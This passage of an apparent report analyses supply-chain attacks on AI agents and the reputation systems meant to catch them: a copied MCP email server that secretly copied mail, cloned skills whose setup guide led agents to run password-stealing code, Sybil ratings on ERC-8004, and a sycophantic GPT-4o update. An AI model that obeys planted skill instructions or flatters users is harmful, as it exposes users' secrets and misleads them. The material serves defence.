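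If an automatic service had built the archive from the public source, Jia Tan could not have added a private script, but could still have put the command in the public source, where more people would have had a chance of noticing it.

### The email tool that copied its users' mail

A much simpler betrayal affected agents in September 2025. Postmark, which sends email for other businesses' software, offered the code for an official MCP server on GitHub. A developer with the account name "phanpak" copied that code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email, including any invoices or password resets an agent sent with the tool, to an address at a domain that seemed to belong to the developer.

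Postmark says that the package was an impersonation that "built trust over 15 versions", and that the company had not published its server on npm before the incident. Koi's account differs slightly, describing the developer as a Paris software engineer with a real name and a history of legitimate projects who may have turned bad. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions, so it is unclear whether they planned the theft from the start.

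The clean versions of postmark-mcp all came out within about two days, though Koi also writes that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates version 1.0.0 to September 15 and version 1.0.18 to September 17. A user who counted 15 good versions would have greatly overestimated the evidence, since a developer can publish 15 versions in an afternoon.

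The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643. Koi guessed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, or about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Koi calls this an estimate, and nothing in its report confirms the 20% or the number of emails. Some downloads would have come from scanners and mirrors instead of users.

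A hash of the tool definition would not have caught the change, because in the code Snyk published, the attacker's address is inside the program, not among the inputs the model sees. The tool also correctly reported each email as sent. A client that had pinned the program files of version 1.0.15 would have been safe, and one that accepted only packages from Postmark's own account would have rejected every version.

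The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but installed copies of 1.0.16 and later kept forwarding mail until users uninstalled them.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* explained how a group of malicious skills had become popular. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills after the security company disclosed them. The report traces most of them to copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On July 2 the attacker copied the whole Paperclip project into a GitHub account with a very similar name. Three days later the copied skills appeared, with their text unchanged, on skills.sh, Vercel's public skill directory.

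On July 11 the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. An agent following the guide would download a program from the attacker's server and run it, and the program would search the computer for passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when Paperclip had to be installed. The skills reached eighth place on the directory's trending list that day.

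By August 2 the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole group. Zenity stresses that these are not separate users, and it doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The skills referred to one another and shared a repository, so one person could easily have added several installs to the total. The counter also didn't reset at the July 11 change, so the malicious guide's count included installs that people had made while the skills were clean.

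The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, both containing the password-stealing code. Researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills remained available for three weeks after they turned malicious. The skills' clean start may have helped, but PyPI also has researchers who routinely scan new packages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a good record. The second package appeared only a week after researchers exposed the first, which suggests that losing a name did little to hinder this attacker.

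Pinning would have helped only if users had pinned a clean commit. The files were clean on July 5, but from July 6 the copied program contained malicious code, even though the skill instructions were still harmless. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found that somebody had reserved hundreds of empty package names, apparently for later attacks.

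### When a good record is worth betraying

A developer with a good reputation can usually earn more from honest work in the future, and would lose that income by stealing. Suppose the invoice reader earns its developer $100 a month, and the developer values each dollar next month at 98 cents today. (All the figures here are illustrative.) The honest income from next month onwards is then worth

100 × (0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + …) = 100 × 0.98 / (1 − 0.98) = $4,900.

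The developer does better by staying honest if betraying the users would bring in $3,000 and end the business for good, but reputation alone isn't enough to deter a betrayal that would bring in $10,000.

Now suppose the developer can start again under a new name and regain the same standing after six months. The betrayal costs only six months of income:

100 × (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁶) = 4,900 × (1 − 0.98⁶) ≈ $559.

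Any theft worth more than $559 is now profitable, and the developer can steal again under a new name. The honest business is worth as much as before, but the threat of losing it is now nearly nine times weaker.

This calculation doesn't fit Jia Tan very well. Work on XZ Utils was unpaid, so Jia Tan had no income from it to protect, and the attack mainly required more than two years of work. Threatening to end a career built under a false name does little to deter someone who created the name for a single use.

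### The cost of cheap names

If new names are free, people have good reason to distrust newcomers, since some may be past cheats who changed names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much honest people lose because of this distrust. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each round, and each can cooperate or cheat. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to each name. A fixed share of the players leaves after every round, and newcomers replace them.

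If nobody can change their name, full cooperation is stable, because players can cheat anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. If name changes are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating forever after a single betrayal, but then one mistake or one malicious person would end cooperation for everyone.

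A more robust solution is for newcomers to pay dues. Established players often cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they will be treated well later. Starting again then costs enough to discourage cheating. If α is the share of players who leave each round, the average gain per player per round is about

1 − α / (2 − α).

If 10% of the community leaves each round, this comes to 0.947, so the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Honest newcomers have to accept a loss because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

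In practice, dues take many forms. The paper's example is new sellers on eBay, who may have to accept lower prices. Windows warnings about new programs have a similar effect on honest developers.

### Selling a good name

A developer can also sell a good name. Friedman and Resnick describe a 1999 model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers can sell their names to less skilled ones. A good name then becomes a weaker sign of skill, but not a worthless one. In Tadelis's 2000 model, the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well until retirement.

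Both effects would apply to the invoice reader. A developer who plans to retire next month has almost none of the $4,900 in future income left to lose, so the fear of losing it no longer deters them from stealing. If a buyer will pay $3,000 for the business as long as its reputation is intact, the developer has a reason to protect that reputation. But an honest buyer with the same prospects wouldn't pay more than $4,900, while a thief who expects to steal $10,000 can offer $6,000, and the bookkeeper might never hear about the sale.

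Browser extensions have had this problem for years. The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that put unused tabs to sleep, had about two million users when its developer sold it to an undisclosed buyer in 2020. Those users automatically received the buyer's updates under the same name. Google removed the extension as malware in February 2021.

A registry could announce each change of owner and make the new owner build a fresh record. This would protect users, but a retiring developer could then sell an honest business for less, and so would have less reason to behave well. Announcing the sale without erasing the record is a reasonable compromise, since users can then decide whether to review the next version. It only works if the registry learns of the sale, and a seller can avoid that by handing over the account password.

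### When reputation increases temptation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) argues that a better reputation does not always make a publisher safer, because it puts more of other people's money within the publisher's reach. People usually assume that it does, because a more reputable publisher has more to lose. The paper models an AI agent that sells a service, but the same reasoning applies to any seller who can easily change names.

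In the model, business depends on how good the agent's ratings are and how much evidence supports them. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals a share of what it is handling and starts again with a poor record. Let f be the fee per dollar handled, θ the share it can steal and β the value today of a dollar in the next period. If reputation changes very slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when

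θ > f / (1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee forever, including the current period. Here is an illustration for a payment agent that could steal 70% of one month's payments, with β again at 0.98:

| Fee | Payments handled per month | Value of all honest fees | One theft | Theft minus fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | $4,000 |
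| 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 | −$3,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | −$6,000 |

Doubling the agent's business doubles the advantage of stealing if the fee is 1%, but doubles the advantage of honesty if the fee is 2%. The table leaves out anything the agent could earn by starting again after a theft, and those earnings would make theft more attractive. The most worrying tools are therefore those that earn very little but handle valuable material, such as postmark-mcp, a free package that handled confidential email.

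Gatta and colleagues also compared two punishments for theft. An agent either keeps its name, with a worse score but part of its long history intact, or must take a new name and lose both its score and its history. In their simulations, theft was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent had to take a new name. A registry that only lowers the average rating of a publisher caught stealing may therefore be too lenient. The result assumes that a new name starts with almost no business, so it doesn't apply to a registry where newcomers can become popular in a week, as the cloned skills did.

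### Deposits

A registry can make betrayal more expensive by requiring a deposit that the publisher forfeits after a proven theft. In the example with a six-month recovery, a $2,500 deposit would raise the cost of betrayal from $559 to about $3,059, if the developer could otherwise get the deposit back. But an honest newcomer who expects to earn $100 a month would have to deposit 25 months' income before making a first sale.

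Friedman and Resnick found the same difficulty with entry fees. If some people are much richer than others, a fee large enough to deter the rich will keep out the poor. Deposits also tie up money that honest publishers could use elsewhere. In the slow-reputation version of Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger deposit helps stop temptation from growing with reputation only if tying up a dollar costs less than 1 − β per period, which is two cents a month in the example.

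Someone must also decide when a publisher forfeits the deposit. The line in postmark-mcp would be an easy case, but Jia Tan also disabled a security feature in XZ Utils by adding what looked like a typing error to a test program. To stop a careful attacker from keeping the money, a registry would have to take deposits for mistakes like that, which would frighten off honest volunteers.

### Costly identities and delayed privileges

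Friedman and Resnick preferred to limit each person to one permanent name per community. A trusted organisation checks a publisher's identity and certifies a name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The publisher stays anonymous but can't get a second certified name after a betrayal. This costs an honest newcomer less than a large deposit would, but it requires a provable legal identity and denies a fresh start to someone who made one bad mistake when young. Criminals could still use stolen identities, as Fox Tempest probably did to get its Windows certificates, and the method doesn't prevent a first betrayal.

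Another option is to give new contributors power slowly. XZ Utils did this informally, since Jia Tan took about 14 months to get from a first contribution to direct write access. A longer wait would make such attacks slower and harder, but it would leave overworked maintainers like Collin without help. Przymus and Durieux warn that too much scrutiny can drive away good volunteers, who look much the same as a patient attacker. They also expect language models to make it easier to produce the small, useful changes that build a reputation. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that a contributor can't earn trust by running a spelling checker.

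Some limits can apply to everyone, regardless of track record. A project can require a second person to approve each release, although many small projects have only one maintainer, and a reviewer can miss things, as Collin seems to have missed the deliberate typo. An agent's client can also restrict what a trusted tool does. If the program running the bookkeeper's agent had compared each outgoing email's recipients with those the agent had chosen, it could have blocked the extra address in postmark-mcp on the first message. An honest newcomer's email tool would pass the same check.

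## Public ratings for agents: the ERC-8004 registry

Before installing an unfamiliar tool, the bookkeeper might want to know what other customers' experience with it has been. ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing that information about AI agents. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger kept jointly by many computers, and anyone can add to this one for a small fee. No company can delete a bad rating from the ledger, and ratings are published without any company checking who wrote them.

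Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025 (Singh, 2026, *What is ERC-8004?*). It has been live on Ethereum since January 2026 and now runs on more than twenty other compatible networks.

### Three registries

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number and a digital token. Whoever owns the token controls the agent's entry, which links to a file describing the agent and where to reach it.
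- **Reputation.** Customers post ratings under the agent's number. A rating consists of a value, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to a longer report, which can include a receipt.
- **Validation.** Independent parties check a particular piece of work, for example by running the task again. Singh reports that the developers withdrew this registry for rework, so it is not part of the official release.

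Anyone can rate any agent from any blockchain address, except the agent owner's address and those the owner has authorised to manage the agent. Creating an address is free, so the owner can get around this restriction by rating from a new one.

Early drafts of *ERC-8004* gave agents more control over who could rate them. In the version by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised that customer to rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's site required a signed permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live registry's rating function, as documented by QuickNode (2026), has no field for a permission. Requiring one would have made it harder for rivals to post false complaints, but a dishonest agent could still have authorised its own fake customers, a weakness described in the later draft.

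### A new agent behind an old number

An agent's ratings stay with its number even if everything behind the number changes. The developer of the invoice reader could rewrite the program, switch to a cheaper model or point the entry at a different server, and the old ratings would remain. An AI developer objected to this in the *ERC-8004* discussion on an Ethereum forum, pointing out that the language model can greatly affect an agent's behaviour but isn't part of its identity. In Singh's words, "last month's feedback describes last month's agent."

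The developer can also sell the number, since it is a transferable token, and the buyer gets the ratings with it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the contract, the program that runs the registry, clears the agent's payment address when the token changes hands. It could also flag the old ratings then, but it leaves them unchanged. A careful client can find the sale in the public ledger and discount any earlier ratings.

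*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes an identity token that can't be transferred. A seller could still hand over the private key that controls it, and the ban on transfers wouldn't cover an owner who keeps the token but replaces the model. Detecting that replacement requires testing how the agent behaves.

### Sixteen false customers

Suppose four real customers each rate the invoice reader 60 out of 100. The developer then creates sixteen addresses and gives the tool 100 from each of them. The average becomes

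(4 × 60 + 16 × 100) / 20 = 92.

This is a Sybil attack, and it is cheap. Xiong and colleagues found that the median fee for posting a rating was $0.0027 on Base, another blockchain, and $0.055 on Ethereum. At those fees, the sixteen false ratings would cost about 4 cents on Base and 88 cents on Ethereum.

The developer needs only one false rating, because the live contract accepts values far above 100. A single rating of 220 also brings the average to 92, since (4 × 60 + 220) / 5 = 92. A rival could instead post −240 and bring the average to zero. Having many honest ratings doesn't help much. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

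Using the median instead of the average would keep the single extreme rating from raising the score, since the median of 60, 60, 60, 60 and 220 is still 60. But it would make the sixteen false customers more effective, because the median of all twenty ratings is 100. Limiting the size of each rating therefore isn't enough if one person can post most of them.

The registry publishes no official score. A client requesting a summary must list the raters to include, so the bookkeeper would need to know which raters are genuine. The client can also filter by label, but raters use the labels inconsistently. Xiong and colleagues found ratings labelled "review" on both a five-point and a 100-point scale, and more than 700 entries that recorded an agent's revenue in the rating field.

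### How many raters look false

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most of the entries were empty or incomplete. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

To find suspected Sybil raters, the researchers identified the address that first sent money to each rater. They grouped raters with the same first funder, then recalculated every agent's average without those groups' ratings.

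| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspected Sybil raters | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median change for affected agents that keep some ratings | −7.0 points | +10.3 points | +9.0 points |

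On these figures, roughly 10,000 of the 155,300 ratings would remain.

An appendix to the study breaks the results down by type of agent, using a slightly larger set of flagged Ethereum ratings. The median fall is 11.0 points for all the affected Ethereum agents that keep other ratings, and 15.9 points for the 144 of them that have a valid description and list a service. Those are the agents a customer might hire, so inflating their ratings would be most worthwhile.

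On the other two blockchains, scores mostly rose when the researchers removed the suspected ratings, so many of these ratings can't have been simple praise. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of the chain's total. Nearly three quarters of their ratings were exactly 70. This looks like an automated program, but its purpose isn't clear from the data.

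A shared first funder suggests a Sybil attack but doesn't prove one. Customers who withdraw from the same exchange may also share a first funder, and a careful attacker can fund each address from a different source. In some cases, the raters' behaviour strengthens the suspicion. One operator on Base funded 80 addresses that each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those addresses did nothing afterwards.

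### Ratings without a sale

Many ratings include no evidence that the rater used the agent. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one from January 30, the day after the Ethereum registry opened. The rater gave an agent 80 points with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry," but the record contains no task or payment.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such evidence in the longer reports attached to ratings. They found neither a payment nor a task reference in 95.4% of the reports on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain. They also found that only 6.2% of raters on Base had ever paid through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests automatically. Those raters wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used free agents or paid in another way, but nobody can confirm that from the ledger.

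Accepting only ratings with a receipt, as Singh recommends, is not enough to keep out fake ones. The registry doesn't check receipts, so a rater can invent one. Even a genuine receipt is weak evidence, because a developer can pay one of their own addresses from another and lose only the transaction fee. On Base, the researchers suspected 92.6% of the ratings that declared a payment, the same share as among those with no evidence at all.

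### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted members

A client can instead give more weight to raters whom other trusted members trust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) developed this idea for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Each member i divides one unit of trust among the members it has had good experiences with, and c_ij is the share that goes to member j. The global trust of member j is then

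t_j = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij t_i + a × p_j.

The sum adds up the trust that each member passes to j, weighted by that member's own trust. The computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

The last term returns a fraction a of all trust to the pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders, in every round. If there are five of them, p_j is 1/5 for each and zero for everyone else. Without this term, a group of fake members who rated only one another could collect trust and never pass it on.

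The formula shows how well this works. Let S be the total trust of a false group whose members rate only one another, and let x be the trust that outsiders pass to the group in each round. Then S = (1 − a)(S + x), which gives

S = (1 − a)x / a.

If no outsider trusts the group, x is zero and the group gets no trust, however many members it has. If outsiders do trust it and a is 0.2 (an illustrative value), the group ends up with 4x by trading praise, five times the 0.8x it would have if its members passed all their trust to outsiders.

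EigenTrust also needs somebody to choose the pre-trusted members, and ERC-8004 was meant to avoid such a central authority. It would also have few ratings between agents to work with. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely rate one another and that the network of ratings is sparse.

### Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* that no symmetric rating system can be made safe from false identities, except a useless one that always gives everyone the same score. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are.

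In the proof, an attacker with a low score creates enough false identities to copy the entire network, including every rating. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so a symmetric system must give the attacker's copy of the top-rated member the same score as the real one.

The theorem assumes that identities are free and that their owner can make them rate each other in any way. Both assumptions are nearly true of ERC-8004, so no formula that treats all its raters alike can solve the problem. The theorem doesn't rule out scores calculated from one user's point of view, because an attacker can copy the bookkeeper's position in the network but can't make the bookkeeper's client start from the copy. EigenTrust is also asymmetric, because it names pre-trusted members, but the fivefold gain shows that an asymmetric system can still be vulnerable.

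### Maximum flow

Maximum flow is an asymmetric method that removes the gain from trading praise. Each user decides how much trust to extend to others, and the client treats these amounts as pipe capacities. An agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the bookkeeper through the network.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) illustrates this with a malicious member who has received two links from honest members, each with a capacity of 10. The malicious member creates four false identities and connects them with links of capacity 1,000. Trust from the honest side still has to pass through the original two links, so no more than 20 can reach the group. A set of links that separates two parts of a network is called a cut, and the flow between those parts cannot exceed the cut's total capacity.

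The sixteen false customers add nothing to the invoice reader's score if no honest user trusts any of them. If an honest user gives one of them 3 units of trust, the sixteen together can add at most 3.

### Anduin

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, use payments instead of declared trust. They work in the research group at Circle, the company that issues the digital currency used in most x402 payments. Their data cover 66,073,201 x402 payments on 16 blockchains from March 23 to August 26, 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

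For each buyer, Anduin starts with the providers the buyer already pays. It then finds those providers' other customers and ranks the other providers they have paid. Ramji and colleagues propose three rules for this. Suppose the bookkeeper has paid a text-recognition service $4. Firm A has paid $8 to that service and $8 to the invoice reader, and Firm B has paid $1 to each.

- **Maximum flow** gives the invoice reader a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the bookkeeper's $4.
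- **Summed flow** calculates each firm's contribution separately. Firm A contributes 4 and Firm B contributes 1, so the score is 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies the bookkeeper's $4 by the number of firms that connect the two providers. This raises the limit to $8, and the score is 8.

Under all three rules, if an attacker spends m dollars at honest providers, the score of the attacker's own service can't exceed m. The attacker can create any number of fake buyers and move any amount of money between them, but only payments to honest providers raise this limit.

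The researchers tested the rules on 813 buyers who paid a new provider for the first time in the 30 days after June 21. They checked how often each rule had ranked that provider first. They then added a simulated attacker to the payment records and calculated the cheapest way to raise the attacker's service in all 813 rankings.

| Rule | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
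|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with the user | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Pure maximum flow predicts poorly because many providers reach the same limit and tie. Amplified flow predicts about as well as counting shared buyers, but it makes first place cost an attacker 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent over 90 days. A top-25 place costs much less, and so does targeting a single buyer. First place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost only $291.

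The payments and the buyers' choices were real, but the attacks were simulated. The test measured whether buyers went on to pay a provider, not whether the provider was any good. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers and that no honest customer has paid the attacker's service. A provider who worked honestly for months before stealing would get real payments and a good score, much as Jia Tan built trust by contributing to XZ before adding a backdoor.

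New providers have no score until someone connected to the buyer pays them. A buyer with no payment history can't get any ranking.

### AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a system that uses maximum flow to limit how much money a user can lose. When the bookkeeper's agent wants to pay a provider $50, a contract on the blockchain checks for paths of trust with at least $50 of unused capacity and reserves that amount. The reserved capacity becomes available again if the bookkeeper reports that the work was satisfactory, but is permanently removed if the bookkeeper reports a problem.

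Honest users' combined losses therefore can't exceed the trust they have extended to dishonest providers. This limit also holds when a provider earns that trust through good work and then cheats its customers, a case Anduin's proof leaves out.

The reservations could also let a malicious buyer use up honest providers' capacity by making false complaints. AgentValve makes the buyer pay honest providers before it can do this, and it limits the length of each path. With a limit of four links, each dollar of trust the attacker uses up can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest members. Much like EigenTrust, the system also needs a set of honest members to supply the first links of trust.

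Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with artificial payments and up to 10,000 false identities. Losses stayed within the limit, but the mathematics guarantees this if the contract works correctly, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is reasonable for a supplier's invoice but 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent.

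### A market for lemons

An agent with only genuine ratings may still be worse than it claims. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares agents to used cars, following a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. If buyers can't tell good agents from bad ones, they will pay only an average price. Providers then have no reason to spend money on reliability, and average quality falls.

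Mittal proposes a layer on top of protocols such as MCP. Providers would publish their measured success rate along with the evidence for it, and buyers would test agents with tasks whose answers they already know. The layer would also keep a record of past results. Providers do better by making honest claims once faking competence costs more than they can gain from it.

Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which good providers succeed 92% of the time and poor ones 55%. When buyers accepted every claim, the market's reliability fell to about 55% within a few rounds. When faking competence cost 1.5 times the gain, reliability stayed near 92%. The simulation used no real agents or language models, and Mittal chose the success rates, so it shows how the model behaves but doesn't estimate how reliable real markets would be. Mittal acknowledges that false identities remain a problem, so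 the layer would still need a defence such as maximum flow.

The proposal does address the weakness in what an ERC-8004 rating is attached to. Each claim names the version of the model behind the agent, and a new version cancels the earlier evidence until somebody tests the agent again. Claims also expire after a set period, such as thirty days. Expiry matters because providers report the version themselves, so a provider who swaps the model without saying so keeps the old record until the claim expires or a buyer detects the change through testing.

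## Hosted models and remote tools that change under a fixed name

Mittal's proposal depends on providers naming the version of the model behind an agent, but a customer can't confirm that name with a hash. Computing one requires the model's bytes, which stay on the provider's machines and are mostly weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The provider could publish a hash of the weights, but the bookkeeper would ordinarily have no way to tell whether the server that read this morning's invoices had loaded those weights.

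Hashing the answers doesn't work well either. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can word its answer differently each time it reads the same invoice. Many remote tools include the current time or a request number in their replies, which would also change the hash.

### What a version name promises

In 2025 Anthropic promised that models with the same snapshot date in their names were identical on every platform and did not change. Its newer names have no date, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* still promises that the company doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing name and ships any update under a new one. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the code that picks each word. Anthropic says a change in that infrastructure is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave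 differently.

Some names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company updated the model behind "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. A developer who builds the invoice reader on that name accepts each new model without reviewing it, just as a developer who pins a plugin to a branch accepts each change to its code.

Providers can also fix a model without changing its name when that name is more specific. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a bug that had weakened their image understanding. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An invoice-reading program that used either model might have read scanned pages better the next day, but its earlier test results no longer described its performance.

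A model can also behave differently in two products under the same name. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly had Grok 4 score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, with no documented version change, while the average through the programming interface (API) stayed at 24.8. The study attributes this to an unannounced configuration change on the website, which API tests would not have detected.

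Even a provider that keeps its promise eventually retires the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that four in five genuine migrations from retired models happened after the model became unavailable. Those developers had to choose a replacement while their software was failing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

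The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

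A rating registry might well have scored the new version higher than the old one, even if every rating was genuine. Thumbs-up ratings measure whether people liked an answer, but the bookkeeper needs to know whether the bank account number is right.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the company's servers all loaded the same unchanging file and that it saw no place where "drift could happen", according to the programmer Willison, who quotes the reply on his blog. In August 2025 Claude's answers got worse because of faults in the software around the model. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

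| Fault | Main models affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| A server setting corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 5 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's report. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

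Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. In a passage of the report that Willison quotes, it also admitted that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A hash of the model's weights would presumably have stayed the same while the problems lasted.

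Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in March and April 2026, involving three changes to its coding agent: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. The company's evaluations again failed to reproduce the complaints at first. When it later ran a broader set, the instruction alone caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. A customer who had tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong, because all three changes were in the product built on top of it.

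### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Public concern about such changes goes back at least to 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised the first version of the study for testing only primes, since a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither had really checked for divisors. The critics also objected to the coding test, which failed answers with extra text around the code and didn't check whether the code was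 correct. They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour but no evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability.

The 84.0% comes from a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites. The critics had avoided composites with small factors, but the revision used random ones from 1,000 to 20,000, about 67% of which are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score (100% + 67%) / 2, or about 84%, without testing any other divisor. GPT-4 may not have done this, but the score is only weak evidence that it could recognise primes.

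The distinction between ability and behaviour may not matter much to someone whose software depends on the answers. The June version often failed to reason step by step when asked, which would have broken a program that relied on those steps. But customers could select either version by date, so a developer who had chosen the March snapshot could have kept using it until OpenAI retired it.

### Detecting a swapped model

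Many developers buy access to models through gateways, companies that resell several providers' models at one address. A dishonest gateway can charge the invoice reader's developer for an expensive model and answer some or all of the requests with a cheap one.

*KBF* (2026) tests whether a gateway serves the model it claims to, using questions at the edge of that model's knowledge. The auditor first puts the questions to the official API, keeps those that get stable answers, and where useful favours ones that a cheaper model answers differently. The auditor then asks the gateway the same questions. In tests on 16 endpoints (addresses that serve a model), the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a dishonest operator money and wrongly rejected none of the 16 genuine models.

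A gateway that swaps only one request in ten is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor runs a local copy of that model and calculates the surprise of each word in an answer, which is the negative logarithm of the word's probability. The score for the whole answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

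Genuine answers should mostly score near zero, but honest providers use different settings, which can shift every score. The method therefore adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, until the batch's scores are centred on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the advertised model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

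The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to expose a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B and answered 10% of requests with another model.

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
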